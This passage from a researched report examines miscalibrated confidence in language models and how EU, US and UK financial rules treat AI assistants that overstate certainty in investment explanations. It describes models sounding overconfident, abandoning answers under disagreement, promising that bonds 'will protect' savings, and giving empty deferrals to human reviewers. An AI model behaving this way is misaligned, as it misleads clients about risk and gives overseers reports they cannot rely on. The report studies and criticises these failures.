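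Leng and colleagues have the best evidence that this bias makes language models overconfident. They retrained a reward model to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones, then used it to train a language model. This model was better calibrated than one trained on the same prompts with the original reward model. On a set of school mathematics problems, the method lowered ECE by 6.4 points and raised accuracy by 2.7 points compared with standard training. The experiments covered only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

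A second method leaves the reward model unchanged and adjusts its score:

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average r) × (s − 0.5)

Here *r* is the score for the response without its confidence statement, and *s* is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. High confidence increases the reward if the response scores above the recent average and reduces it if the response scores below. However, the method still depends on the reward model's scores. If the reward model gives a high score to well-written but mistaken advice, the language model is rewarded for stating high confidence in it.

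It is less clear that human raters cause the bias. *The Polite Liar* (2025) asserts that raters penalize admissions of uncertainty and often choose a confident, slightly wrong response over a hedged, accurate one. That fits the confidence heuristic, but the experiments by Leng, Fein and their colleagues tested reward models, not raters. A reward model could also learn to score hedged responses lower because those in its training data were more often wrong, even if no rater penalized the hedging itself.

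Fein and colleagues found that reward models' bias against hedging is fairly easy to reduce. They took the average difference between a reward model's activations for hedged and direct answers, and removed that component when scoring new responses. Each reward model then scored direct wording higher on questions where it could identify the right answer, and hedged wording higher where it could not.

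### Standing by an answer and giving way

A model's confidence can also change during a conversation. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. A second prompt gave advice from a fictitious adviser model, along with its supposed accuracy, and let the first model answer again. The researchers varied whether the adviser agreed, disagreed or gave no answer, and whether the prompt displayed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx".

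Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see its first answer and in 32.5% when it couldn't. When the first answer was visible and the adviser gave no answer, the model never changed its own, and its confidence was 21 percentage points too high even though it had received no new information. When the first answer was hidden, its confidence was almost exactly right.

Two further tests help explain this. In one, the model had to pick the even number from a pair, and the researchers sometimes replaced its first answer with the wrong one. The model changed 74.5% of those wrong answers, so it wasn't simply copying the displayed answer. In the other, the researchers told the model that the displayed answer came from a different model, and the effect disappeared, so the extra confidence seems to depend on the model treating the answer as its own.

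Disagreement had the opposite effect. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to:

(0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, disagreement lowered its confidence on average 2.6 times as much as it should have. In this example, its confidence would fall from 80% to about 37%, and it would switch answers. Agreement raised its confidence only slightly more than it should have. The researchers suggest that RLHF may make models too deferential, but ordinary deference would also make them overreact to agreement.

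These confidence figures come from token probabilities, so they don't show whether the model's wording changed in the same way. The main results also come from a small model, although GPT-4o showed both effects. If these effects carry over to advice, an assistant that recommends bonds and then explains why could be overconfident because its recommendation is already in the text. If the client then objects, the assistant could abandon good advice.

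Models became more confident of winning as they debated each other in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025). Ten models from early 2025 or before held 60 three-round debates on policy questions. After writing each speech, a model privately estimated its chance of winning. Only one side can win, so accurate estimates for the two sides must average 50%. The models' average estimate rose from 72.9% at the start to 83.3% at the end. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished with estimates of 75% or more.

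Confidence also rose when models debated copies of themselves, from 64.1% to 75.2%. Telling them that their chance of winning was exactly 50% lowered their average starting confidence to 50.0%, but confidence still rose to 57.1%.

Each model had to argue for an assigned side, which may itself raise confidence. It also stated its chance of winning after writing its latest speech but before seeing its opponent's. College debaters in an earlier study were similarly overconfident at the start, giving themselves a 65% chance on average, though their estimates varied much more. The latitude experiment showed models only a contrary answer and its stated accuracy, whereas the debates gave them a case to defend. An assistant might therefore give way to a client who says "I think you're wrong" but become more confident when told to write a case for a product. Both studies explain how confidence can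 change during a conversation, but not why a model's first answer sounds too sure.

### Training with a squared penalty

The standard remedy in training is to score the stated confidence as well as the answer. Let *q* be the stated confidence, and let *y* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is one point for a right answer minus a squared penalty, the same quantity that the Brier score averages:

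R = y − (q − y)²

A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the true chance of being right is *p*, the expected reward is:

E[R] = p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when *q* equals *p* and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.36 for stating 60%, 0.24 for stating 95% and 0.20 for stating 100%. Under right-or-wrong grading, the average would be 0.60 in all three cases.

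When the model states its true chance of being right, *p*, it scores *p*² on average, so it also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right. The point for correctness is essential because, with the penalty alone, a model could give a deliberately wrong answer, state 0% confidence and lose nothing, while an honest 60% answer would lose 0.24 on average. A logarithmic penalty has this flaw even with the point for correctness, because it grows without limit as confidence in a wrong answer approaches 100%. An honest 60% answer would then score −0.07 on average, while a deliberate mistake would score zero.

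#### Gains, costs and transfer

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with this reward and compared it with the model trained on correctness alone. They also tested a more expensive alternative, a second model trained to predict whether the first one's answers are right:

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other sets | ECE, six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
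| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness and squared penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The squared penalty nearly eliminated calibration error on the training task but lowered accuracy by about one point. Responses also became longer, averaging 249 tokens instead of 92, because they included an analysis of uncertainty before the confidence score. When the researchers instructed the model to skip that analysis, responses shrank to 113 tokens and expected calibration error (ECE) rose to 0.09, still far lower than without the penalty.

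The improvement carried over only partly to new tasks, where stated confidence was still off by 21 points on average. The model also sometimes gave different answers to the same question with confidence levels that added up to more than 100%, although only one answer could be right.

Training on mathematics gave similar results, with an expected calibration error of 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 on other subjects, compared with 0.26 and 0.49 when the model was trained for correctness alone. Showing the model 500 examples of uncertainty analysis beforehand reduced these errors to 0.08 and 0.18, but accuracy on the other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. A firm that trained an assistant on quiz questions and used it for pension advice would be relying on calibration carrying over from one subject to another.

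#### Confidence stuck near the top

The derivation shows which confidence level earns the most reward, but not whether training will find it. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, asked three reasoning models for their confidence before any such training. Fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 50%, and the models also stated high confidence in wrong answers. A model learns only from the confidence levels it tries, so if it almost always writes "95%", training can rarely reward it for writing "40%".

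They then trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with the squared penalty. ECE fell, but the model became no better at giving its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. On a harder mathematics test, its accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easier one, but its stated confidence was only 9.7% lower. Damani and colleagues did see the confidence of right and wrong answers separate on HotpotQA, but they started from a model that had only been pretrained.

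Wang and colleagues propose first training the model on a full range of confidence levels. They have it answer each question 50 times, then set the confidence for each response halfway between the share of right answers and that response's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 20 of the 50 answers are right, the right ones get 70% and the wrong ones 20%, which average 40%, the actual share of right answers. The model learns from the confidence figures on all responses but from the reasoning only on correct ones, so that it doesn't learn to repeat mistakes. They report lower calibration error across 16 benchmarks, with similar accuracy.

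*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) finds the same clustering but proposes a different solution. It stops treating confidence as text the model writes, so training can correct the confidence value directly. The paper reports better accuracy and calibration on mathematics and code.

All these methods need questions with known answers, which long-term financial advice lacks. They also score only the confidence number given for the final answer, not the sentences around it. An assistant could write that bonds "will protect" the retirement client's savings, add "confidence: 60%", and receive no penalty for the first statement.

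### Remedies without retraining

#### Prompting

Asking a model to analyse its uncertainty is the easiest remedy but the least dependable. When Damani and colleagues asked this of the model trained only on correctness, its ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.34 on HotpotQA and from 0.46 to 0.39 on the other tasks, far smaller reductions than training with the penalty achieved.

Stating a penalty for wrong answers in the prompt can fail to make models abstain. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gave 11 models 1,273 medical questions at five penalty levels, and no model abstained on any of them. With a penalty of 5 or more, every model's expected score was below zero, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher. On graduate-level science questions, some models abstained more often when penalized. GPT-4o abstained on 4.9% of them without a penalty and on 20.8% with a penalty of 100. The thresholds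 that Kalai and colleagues propose may therefore change little until developers train models to respond to them.

Unlike the squared penalty, prompting can directly change the wording of a rationale. Tao and colleagues found that asking for hedges made the hedges better calibrated, though much more for some models than others. But a general instruction doesn't identify which claims need a hedge. The retirement client's assistant might add "may" to the well-established claim that inflation erodes savings, but leave "will protect" unchanged.

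#### Repeated sampling

Asking a model the same question several times can reveal claims that it contradicts. To check a rationale this way, a firm would have to split the rationale into claims and compare each one with the other responses. Ten extra responses cost roughly ten times as much as one. The change-of-mind results suggest starting a new conversation each time, since a model that can see its first answer is likely to repeat it.

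Averaging several confidence estimates for the same answer helps less. Damani and colleagues had their model analyse its uncertainty several times and averaged the results, but calibration improved only modestly because the estimates were usually close together. Neither form of sampling catches a false claim that the model makes consistently and confidently.

#### Recalibrating the scores

A firm can also correct confidence figures after the model has produced them. *Temperature scaling* divides the model's raw scores for the possible answers by a constant, *T*, before converting them into probabilities:

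confidence in answer i = exp(xᵢ ÷ T) ÷ Σ exp(xⱼ ÷ T)

Here *x* is the raw score, and the sum covers all the possible answers. A *T* above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. Kumaran and colleagues found that a *T* of 3.3 worked best for Gemma 3 12B on the latitude questions, giving an ECE of 0.09. With two possible answers, this *T* lowers 99% confidence to 80% and 90% confidence to 66%.

Choosing *T* requires known outcomes for similar questions, and a value that works for questions about latitudes may not work for questions about bond funds. When a question has two options, the method doesn't change the order of the confidence figures, so they separate right answers from wrong ones no better than before.

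Recalibration also leaves the text unchanged. A client might see "80%" and still read "will protect" in the paragraph beside it. The firm could rewrite the paragraph to match, but a single figure for the recommendation doesn't show which sentence to soften. It is nearly certain that the client has little time to recover from a loss, but less certain that bonds will protect them.

### What developers ask of their models

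Under Anthropic's published norm, its Claude models should convey neither more nor less confidence than they have. This applies to wording as well as numbers. Claude would breach the norm by writing that bonds "will protect" the client if it doubted that they would.

Measured behaviour has fallen short of that standard in some tests and come close in others. In Tao and colleagues' test of obscure facts, Claude Sonnet 4's wording was much better calibrated when it was told to hedge, so it could evidently express doubt more accurately than it did by default. In Michael and colleagues' life-expectancy test, the same model's stated confidence was on average close to the true probability.

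Neither test measures compliance directly, because both compare confidence with whether answers are correct, but the norm refers to the model's own confidence. A firmly worded false claim can still comply if the model's confidence in it is consistently high.

The norm also competes with how developers grade and compare their models. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, compare two hypothetical models that are identical except that one indicates when it is unsure and the other always guesses, which earns the second model a higher score on most current benchmarks.

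## What financial rules require of an explanation

Anthropic chose its own norm on confidence, but a bank or broker has legal duties about what it tells a client. *Suitability* rules require investment advice to fit the client's aims, finances and ability to bear loss, and some also require the firm to explain why it fits. Separate communication rules cover what the firm tells the client generally, including how certain it sounds. Moving the retirement client from shares into bonds could therefore satisfy the suitability rules, while telling her "this will protect your savings" breaks the communication rules.

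The main EU, US and UK rules don't specify how probable an outcome must be before a firm may write that it "will" happen. Whether such a statement complies is therefore a matter of interpretation, and a regulator would look at the whole conversation, including any warnings near the statement.

### The European Union

The main EU law is the second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II), which member states have written into national law. Delegated Regulation 2017/565 adds detail and applies directly.

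Article 24 of MiFID II requires all information that an investment firm addresses to clients to be "fair, clear and not misleading". Article 44 of the regulation turns this into more specific conditions, including these:

- The information must be accurate, and if it mentions a benefit, it must also give a fair and prominent indication of the relevant risks.
- The average member of the audience must be likely to understand it.
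- It must not disguise, diminish or obscure important statements or warnings.
- Any information about future performance must rest on reasonable assumptions supported by objective data, and must carry a prominent warning that forecasts are not a reliable guide.

"This will protect your savings" mentions a benefit and no risk, so on its own it probably fails the first condition. A line at the foot of the screen saying that investments can fall in value might not be prominent enough to help. It would also contradict the promise, leaving the client to guess which to believe. "This should reduce the damage if shares fall, but bonds can lose value too" puts the benefit and the risk together.

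#### The suitability statement

MiFID II requires firms to explain part of the reasoning behind their investment advice. A firm that gives such advice must ask about the client's knowledge and experience, finances, capacity for loss, objectives and risk tolerance. It must then give a retail client a written statement, normally before the transaction, setting out the advice and how it meets her preferences and objectives. Article 54 of the accompanying regulation adds that the statement must refer to how long she wants to invest, her knowledge, her attitude to risk and her capacity for loss.

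That list includes neither the odds that the advice will work nor what drove a model's choice. *One Size Fits None* found that stated risk tolerance accounted for most of the variation in GPT-4o's share allocations. A firm using such a model could produce a statement that discusses the client's time horizon and capacity for loss at length, although neither had much influence on the recommendation. The statement would meet the rule's requirement to explain why the advice suits the client, but it wouldn't faithfully describe how the model reached it.

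The duty to provide a suitability statement applies only to investment advice, which MiFID II defines as a personal recommendation about particular financial instruments. "Move part of your savings into bonds" doesn't specify an instrument, so it may count as general guidance. "Buy this bond fund" is advice if the investment firm presents it as suitable for the client or bases it on the client's circumstances. Article 24 applies to the wording in both cases, so the firm is responsible for a claim that bonds "will protect" the client's savings even if its recommendation is vague.

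#### Automated advice

Under Article 54, a firm that gives advice through an automated or partly automated system remains fully responsible for assessing suitability. The European Securities and Markets Authority, which coordinates national regulators, said in a May 2024 public statement that a firm's management is responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them.

### The United States

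FINRA, which oversees US brokers, bans any "false, exaggerated, unwarranted, promissory or misleading" claim in a broker's communications under Rule 2210. The rule also requires brokers to present risks and benefits in a balanced way. "Will protect" is a promise about an uncertain result, so "promissory" describes it most directly.

"Unwarranted" is closest to overstatement as defined here. A claim is unwarranted, in the ordinary sense, if the speaker lacks grounds for it, even if it later comes true. A breach of Rule 2210 doesn't depend on intent, so a broker couldn't defend the sentence by showing that the model's confidence in it was high.

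The ban covers messages to a single client as well as advertisements, but the review requirements differ. If a broker sends a communication to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days, a qualified supervisor must usually approve it before use. A chat reply to one client is normally correspondence, which the broker must supervise but need not approve in advance. An assistant could therefore make much the same promise to thousands of clients, in slightly different words each time, before any supervisor read it.

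#### Brokers' recommendations

Regulation Best Interest, a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule, governs brokers' recommendations to retail customers. The broker must have a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation is in the customer's best interest, given the customer's circumstances and the recommendation's risks, rewards and costs. The SEC judges this by the facts at the time of the recommendation, not by how the investment turned out. The rule covers investment strategies as well as individual securities, so advice to move from shares into bonds can fall under it even if the broker names no fund.

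Unlike the EU rules, Regulation Best Interest doesn't require the broker to explain to the client in writing why each recommendation suits her. A US broker's assistant could recommend the move with hardly any reasons, but Rule 2210 applies to any reasons it gives.

#### Investment advisers

Investment advisers, who are paid for advice, have a fiduciary duty under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 to put the client's interests first. Rule 2210 applies to them only if they are also FINRA members, but Section 206 of the Act bans fraud and deceit, including misleading statements about facts that would matter to a reasonable client. A promise that her retirement savings are safe would very likely matter to such a client.

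In *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963), the Supreme Court held that the SEC could stop a deceptive practice under the Investment Advisers Act without proving that the adviser intended to injure clients or that clients were injured. An adviser whose AI assistant writes that bonds "will protect" a client could therefore be in breach even if nobody meant to deceive the client and the bonds did well.

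The SEC's marketing rule is more specific and bans factual claims that an adviser has no reasonable basis for believing it can substantiate. But it covers advertisements, and a reply to one existing client about her own portfolio usually isn't one.

### The United Kingdom

After leaving the EU, the UK kept the requirement that communications be fair, clear and not misleading. In July 2023, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers, added the Consumer Duty. It requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, act in good faith and avoid causing foreseeable harm, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025).

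The Duty's section on consumer understanding requires communications to meet customers' information needs, be likely to be understood, and equip customers to make decisions that are "effective, timely and properly informed". "This will protect your savings" is easy to understand but leaves the client badly informed, and if she keeps no cash in reserve because of it, she has made a worse decision.

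The rules also cover one-to-one exchanges, including interactive dialogue online. Where appropriate, the firm must tailor its message to the customer and ask whether she understands it, particularly when the information prompts a decision. An assistant could comply by asking the customer what she expects to happen to her savings if interest rates rise. If she replies that they are protected, it can correct her before she acts.

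Firms must test communications before use where appropriate, and monitor their effects. Suppose a firm shows the assistant's reply to 100 customers and asks how likely the bond fund is to lose 10% in a year. If 80 of them say it can't happen, but funds of that kind have lost that much in one year out of ten, the wording has misled most of its readers. Asking only whether they found the reply clear would miss the problem. The firm can't test every reply a language model might write, but it can test samples and search its records for phrases such as "will protect".

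The UK's General Data Protection Regulation also requires firms to give people meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions and their likely consequences, according to Faegre Drinker. This is closer to requiring a faithful explanation than to requiring accurate statements of certainty, since a firm could describe how its system works and still overstate how often its recommendations succeed.

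### When the recommended action was suitable

In all three jurisdictions, a suitable recommendation doesn't excuse a misleading sentence about it. Suitability can greatly affect compensation, though, because a client normally has to show that the wording caused her loss.

Suppose the client has £200,000 in shares and £20,000 in cash. The assistant makes a suitable recommendation, to move £100,000 from shares into a bond fund, and adds that this "will protect" her savings. She follows the advice and, because she now thinks the fund is safe, puts her cash into it as well. The fund then falls by 15%.

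She loses £15,000 on the money she moved from shares. If honest wording would have led her to make the same move, the overstatement didn't cause that loss. She loses another £3,000 on her cash reserve. That loss is easier to trace to the promise, since the assistant never recommended investing the reserve and she did so because she believed the fund couldn't fall. If she had left the reserve alone, the promise would still have been misleading, but she would have had little to claim for.

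A firm that waits for complaints will hear about few overstatements attached to good advice, because most clients won't have lost money over the wording and those who did may blame the market. Regulators can act before a loss occurs, but they need some way to find the overstatements.

### Advice from a general chatbot

The same client could put her question to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini and get the same promise. In the UK, the legal position would be very different, because financial regulation applies to particular activities. *When The Chatbot Becomes The Adviser* (2026), by the law firm Hassans, sets out four levels of help. Financial education explains how things work, and guidance helps people understand their options without telling them what to do. Targeted support, which the FCA introduced in April 2026, lets firms suggest ready-made options to groups of customers in similar circumstances.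 Advice is a personal recommendation and carries the heaviest duties.

Hassans points out that, in one conversation, a chatbot can explain what a tax-free savings account is, compare the alternatives and then, if pressed, tell the user what it would do in her position. But its developer isn't a financial firm and didn't set out to give financial advice. Hassans considers it an open question whether the chatbot is giving advice "by way of business", one of the tests for regulation.

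The FCA doesn't regulate general-purpose chatbots, but a tool deployed specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within its remit, according to the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*. If a bank's assistant and a general-purpose chatbot wrote the same sentence to a client, the Consumer Duty would therefore apply only to the bank's assistant.

US law has a similar gap. Rule 2210 binds FINRA's members, and a chatbot developer isn't normally one. The Advisers Act covers those in the business of giving advice about securities for compensation. It excludes genuine publishers, and in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) the Supreme Court applied that exclusion to investment newsletters because their advice was impersonal. The exclusion is harder to apply to a chatbot that has asked about the client's age and savings. In the EU, MiFID II applies to firms that provide investment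 services as a regular business, so whether it covers a developer depends largely on whether answering clients' questions counts as providing those services.

General consumer law may still apply. For example, the UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans misleading commercial practices. But such laws mainly concern how businesses promote and sell their products, and it is less clear that they cover a chatbot's mistaken claim about another company's bond fund.

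#### What young investors believe

Many people don't know where the boundary is. On 24 July 2026, the FCA surveyed 666 UK adults aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or would consider buying some within a year. It published the results in August.

| Belief or attitude | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| It is necessary to check the sources that AI cites | 86% |
| AI can give inaccurate information | 73% |
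| Trust AI tools | 56% |
| AI-generated financial information is regulated (wrong) | 44% |
| It is fine to base an investment decision solely on AI output | 38% |
| They would get compensation if AI advice went wrong (wrong) | 32% |

Although 86% of respondents saw a need to check sources, 38% thought it fine to invest on AI output alone. These figures add up to 124%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 24% held both views. Some people apparently know that AI makes mistakes in general but still think they can rely on it for a particular decision.

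With 666 respondents, the sampling error is about four percentage points either way. The respondents were young and interested in investing, so the 44% shouldn't be applied to all adults. The survey also recorded people's beliefs, not whether they lost money by acting on them.

A larger survey for the FCA suggests that confusion about compensation extends to other age groups. In April 2026, 5,026 users of retail financial services considered a case where someone gets advice on investment options from a general-purpose AI tool. Only 40% correctly said there was no formal route to recourse, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). The other 60% may include people who didn't know as well as people who expected compensation.

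Advisers have also reported some harm. Citizens Advice's *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services*, submitted as evidence to the FCA's review of AI, reports that clients have acted on bad advice from language models. The charity's advisers also struggle to persuade clients whose chatbot told them something different. These are advisers' observations, so they don't show how common the problem is.

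#### The Mills Review

The FCA's board commissioned its executive director Sheldon Mills to examine how AI could change retail financial services by 2030. Mills (2026) found in *The Mills Review*, published on 6 July, that the overall regulatory framework, including the Consumer Duty, was sound. The firms and other organizations that responded mainly wanted to know how the existing rules apply to AI. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), therefore expects the Duty to stay as it is, with clarification of how it applies to autonomous systems.

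The boundary is the weaker part of the framework. Mills warns that general-purpose tools could shape people's financial decisions without clear oversight. About 26% of consumers trust such tools for financial advice, while only 9% use traditional advice. He recommends that, within three to six months, the FCA review how people use the tools for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt, but he doesn't propose extending regulation to them now. As Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* explains, the FCA should then amend its guidance, recommend a change in the law to the government or keep its current approach.

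Hassans makes a good argument for caution. It thinks that regulating every general-purpose model would be unworkable and would probably lead developers to make their chatbots refuse questions about money, so people who can't afford an adviser would lose a source of help. Leaving the boundary alone also has a drawback, because regulated firms can't freely offer the personal help that chatbots already give. As a possible middle course, Hassans suggests that a regulator could permit a system to make recommendations on certain products or to certain customers, then widen the permission as evidence builds up.

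Mills also describes how the human role changes as AI takes on more of the work. When the AI is a "consultant", it recommends and the person decides. An "approver" authorizes actions the AI has prepared, and an "observer" monitors the results while the AI acts within agreed limits. An overstated explanation can affect the person's choice in the first two arrangements. In the third, the money may have moved before she reads any explanation, so she depends more on the limits and on how honestly the system described its reliability when she set them.

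#### The regulator's response

The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told a parliamentary committee on 13 October 2026 that the boundary may eventually have to move, but that this was a question for society and Parliament (Legal 500, *AI In Financial Services*, 2026). For now, the FCA intends to make full use of its existing powers.

Six days later, Rusu (2026), the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, presented the FCA's response to Mills in *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*. The FCA is taking six of the seven recommendations into its current work. Instead of creating the seventh, a new public-interest tool to help people manage money, it will build on existing projects, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). COVER's *AI blurring the line between regulated and unregulated financial advice* reports that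 Rusu wants people to understand better where the boundary now lies and doesn't think widening the FCA's remit is enough.

She asked providers of general-purpose tools for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" on financial information and advice. EconoTimes notes that the FCA set no deadline.

Disclaimers could correct the mistaken beliefs about regulation and compensation, which are simple matters of fact, but they are less suited to correcting overstatement. If the same notice appears under every answer, the client can't learn from it that "inflation erodes savings" is well established and "bonds will protect you" isn't. Most of the young investors already know that AI can be wrong, so repeating it may add little. In the Bayreuth experiment, disclosing a bank's conflict of interest left its chatbot about as persuasive as before. That was a different kind of warning, but the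 result is a reason to test disclaimers before relying on them.

### Guidance and voluntary standards

MiFID II, the EU regulation, the US rules and the Consumer Duty are binding, so a regulator can punish a firm that breaks them. Guidance shows how a regulator interprets its rules. In Regulatory Notice 24-09, from June 2024, FINRA added no new rules but reminded brokers that its existing ones apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology.

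The examples of good and poor practice that the FCA published with Rusu's speech are also guidance. They cover AI tools that a firm builds, buys or gives its staff to support decisions, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) stresses that the examples create no new regulatory expectations. But a firm that ignores them may find it harder to argue that it took its existing duties seriously.

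The Paypers lists "overstating capabilities" among the FCA's examples of poor practice. That seems to refer to claims about what a tool can do, such as advertising that an assistant can plan a whole retirement. A firm could advertise its assistant modestly and still let it write "will protect" in its replies. The more general duty to properly inform customers covers that wording better than the example does.

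Voluntary standards bind only those who adopt them, but they can be more precise than binding rules. Consumer Reports, a US non-profit that tests products, has a principle that AI financial products should be calibrated to genuine uncertainty. This rules out understating certainty as well as overstating it, while explanation honesty covers only overstatement. It is also more specific than "not misleading", because a firm can check its assistant's stated certainty against outcomes where it has them and against the evidence where it doesn't.

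Nobody can fine a firm merely for falling short of the principle, but a regulated firm could use it as a practical test of whether its explanations are fair and its customers properly informed. For developers of general chatbots outside the regulatory boundary, following such a principle would be voluntary, much as Anthropic's norm is.

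## Whether explanations need supervision separate from accuracy

A firm could check its assistant by measuring only how often the recommendations are right, and trust that the explanations are about as good. Financial rules make the firm responsible for what it tells clients, but they don't settle whether it needs a separate measure of explanation quality. The argument that it does runs as follows:

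1. Clients and reviewers often cannot check the advice itself.
2. They act on the explanation.
3. Accurate advice can come with an unsound explanation.
4. Firms should therefore test explanations separately from accuracy, and record the results.

The conclusion also assumes that a test can tell sound explanations from unsound ones without making explanations worse. This assumption is missing from the list and is more open to doubt than anything on it.

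### What people can check

*Robo-advisers* are automated services that recommend investments. According to *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (2025), clients can't see how most of them work, because the models are proprietary, or how revenue-sharing deals can bias their recommendations. A client could still judge the advice by asking another adviser, but that may cost money, and if the two disagree, she may wait years to learn which was right.

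People are good at spotting some errors, though. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, a research note published by the FCA, asked 8,860 UK adults to judge five invented credit applications. The note gives its authors' views, not the regulator's policy. Participants saw the applicant's profile, an algorithm's decision and an explanation, then accepted or challenged the decision. They earned money for correct answers. Two of the decisions were correct, and the other three were wrongful rejections:

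- *Wrong data*: the algorithm's data showed a debt collection account that the applicant didn't have.
- *Too much weight on one factor*: the algorithm rejected someone earning £180,000 because of debt collection accounts alone.
- *A relevant factor ignored*: the algorithm rejected someone earning £280,000 without considering income.

Participants could find the data error by comparing two entries. To catch the other two errors, an overweighted factor and an ignored factor, they had to judge whether the algorithm's reasoning made sense. Among participants whose explanation only listed the available data, 92% caught the data error, 77% the overweighted factor and 51% the ignored factor.

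So people can check the facts about themselves that advice relies on, and an explanation that states those facts helps them do it. A firm's reviewer can check more, because she has the client's file and the fund's documents. Judgments are harder to check, such as how much a short time horizon should count against holding shares. Even there, the 51% figure depends on what the researchers counted as an error. They used a simplified model of who misses payments, so a participant who thought the rejection reasonable on other grounds was counted as wrong.

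### How explanations change judgments

Belton and colleagues randomly assigned participants to four kinds of explanation. One listed all the data available to the algorithm, including data it didn't use. Another showed only the factors it used, with their importance and direction. A third combined parts of both, and the last added the exact decision rule. The table gives the share of participants who judged correctly, and the share who felt confident about challenging a wrong decision:

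| | Available data | Factors used | Combination | Combination plus rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five decisions | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| Wrong data | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Too much weight on one factor | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Relevant factor ignored | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| Felt confident | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |

Learning how the algorithm worked made people more confident but worse at catching its faulty reasoning. The researchers suggest that people who saw the algorithm's rule checked whether it had been followed and stopped asking whether the rule was sensible. They hadn't designed the experiment to test that explanation.

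The rule accurately described how the algorithm decided. An explanation can therefore be faithful, claim no more certainty than it should, and still leave readers worse at judging the decision. The effect on overall accuracy would probably be smaller in practice, because three of the five decisions here were wrong and a working lender should be wrong less often. On the two correct decisions, more than 90% of people in every group judged correctly, and the explanations made no significant difference.

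Every group received an explanation, so the experiment shows that the kind of explanation matters but doesn't test whether having one does. *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021) describes an earlier experiment that included a group without explanations. On the last day, participants could pay to keep receiving investment advice from an AI system, and they offered more for advice with explanations. The paper also reports that more detailed explanations substantially reduced the drop in use after the system failed. Whether those participants were right to keep using the system depends on whether the failure was bad luck or a sign that it gave poor advice.

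However, the recommendation itself may matter more than the reasons given for it, as it apparently did in the field experiment by Lane and colleagues. That limits how much decisions overall could improve with better explanations. Explanations are still worth checking, because the rationales in that experiment swayed screeners on the subjective rejections.

### Accurate decisions and empty reasons

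An accuracy score doesn't evaluate the reasons given for a recommendation, so it can't guarantee that they are sound. Few studies have measured how often recommendations in financial work are accurate but backed by unsound reasons, or the reverse.

de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González (2026), in *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance*, measured it for *deferrals*, in which a model passes a case to a human. The two work at Santander AI Lab, the Spanish bank's research group. A useful deferral tells the reviewer what is missing, why it matters and what would settle the case. A model can also write that a case needs further review because it is complex, which may satisfy the bank's policy but gives the reviewer nothing to work with.

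The researchers had Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, decide invented banking cases such as credit applications, fraud alerts and sanctions checks. Each case had a risk score, a measure of how complete the file was, an amount of money and any regulatory warnings. The model could approve, approve conditionally, escalate, defer or decline, and had to give reasons. It worked under two arrangements:

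- *Written policy*: the model read the policy as an instruction and interpreted it.
- *Fixed rules*: software outside the model also decided clear-cut cases, for example by declining any with a sanctions warning and a risk score above 0.9. It sent back reasons that were too short or repetitive, and controlled how the model generated and chose between possible decisions.

Each arrangement faced 300 cases in each of four conditions: normal files, slightly higher risk scores, missing information, and cases near the rules' cut-offs.

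#### Scoring a deferral

A program scored each deferral from 0 to 1 on specificity (does it name details of the case?), explanation (does it give a reason why they prevent a decision?) and resolution (does it state what would settle the case?). The study derives two measures from these scores. A deferral counts as *empty* if it scores below 0.3 on specificity or explanation. Its *informativeness* is the geometric mean of the three scores:

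informativeness = (specificity × explanation × resolution)^(1/3)

One deferral in the study mentioned "the complexity of the situation", unnamed risk factors and a possible need for more information. It scored 0.25, 0.45 and 0.20, so its informativeness was 0.28, and it counted as empty because 0.25 is below 0.3. Because the scores are multiplied, a deferral that scores zero on any of them has zero informativeness.

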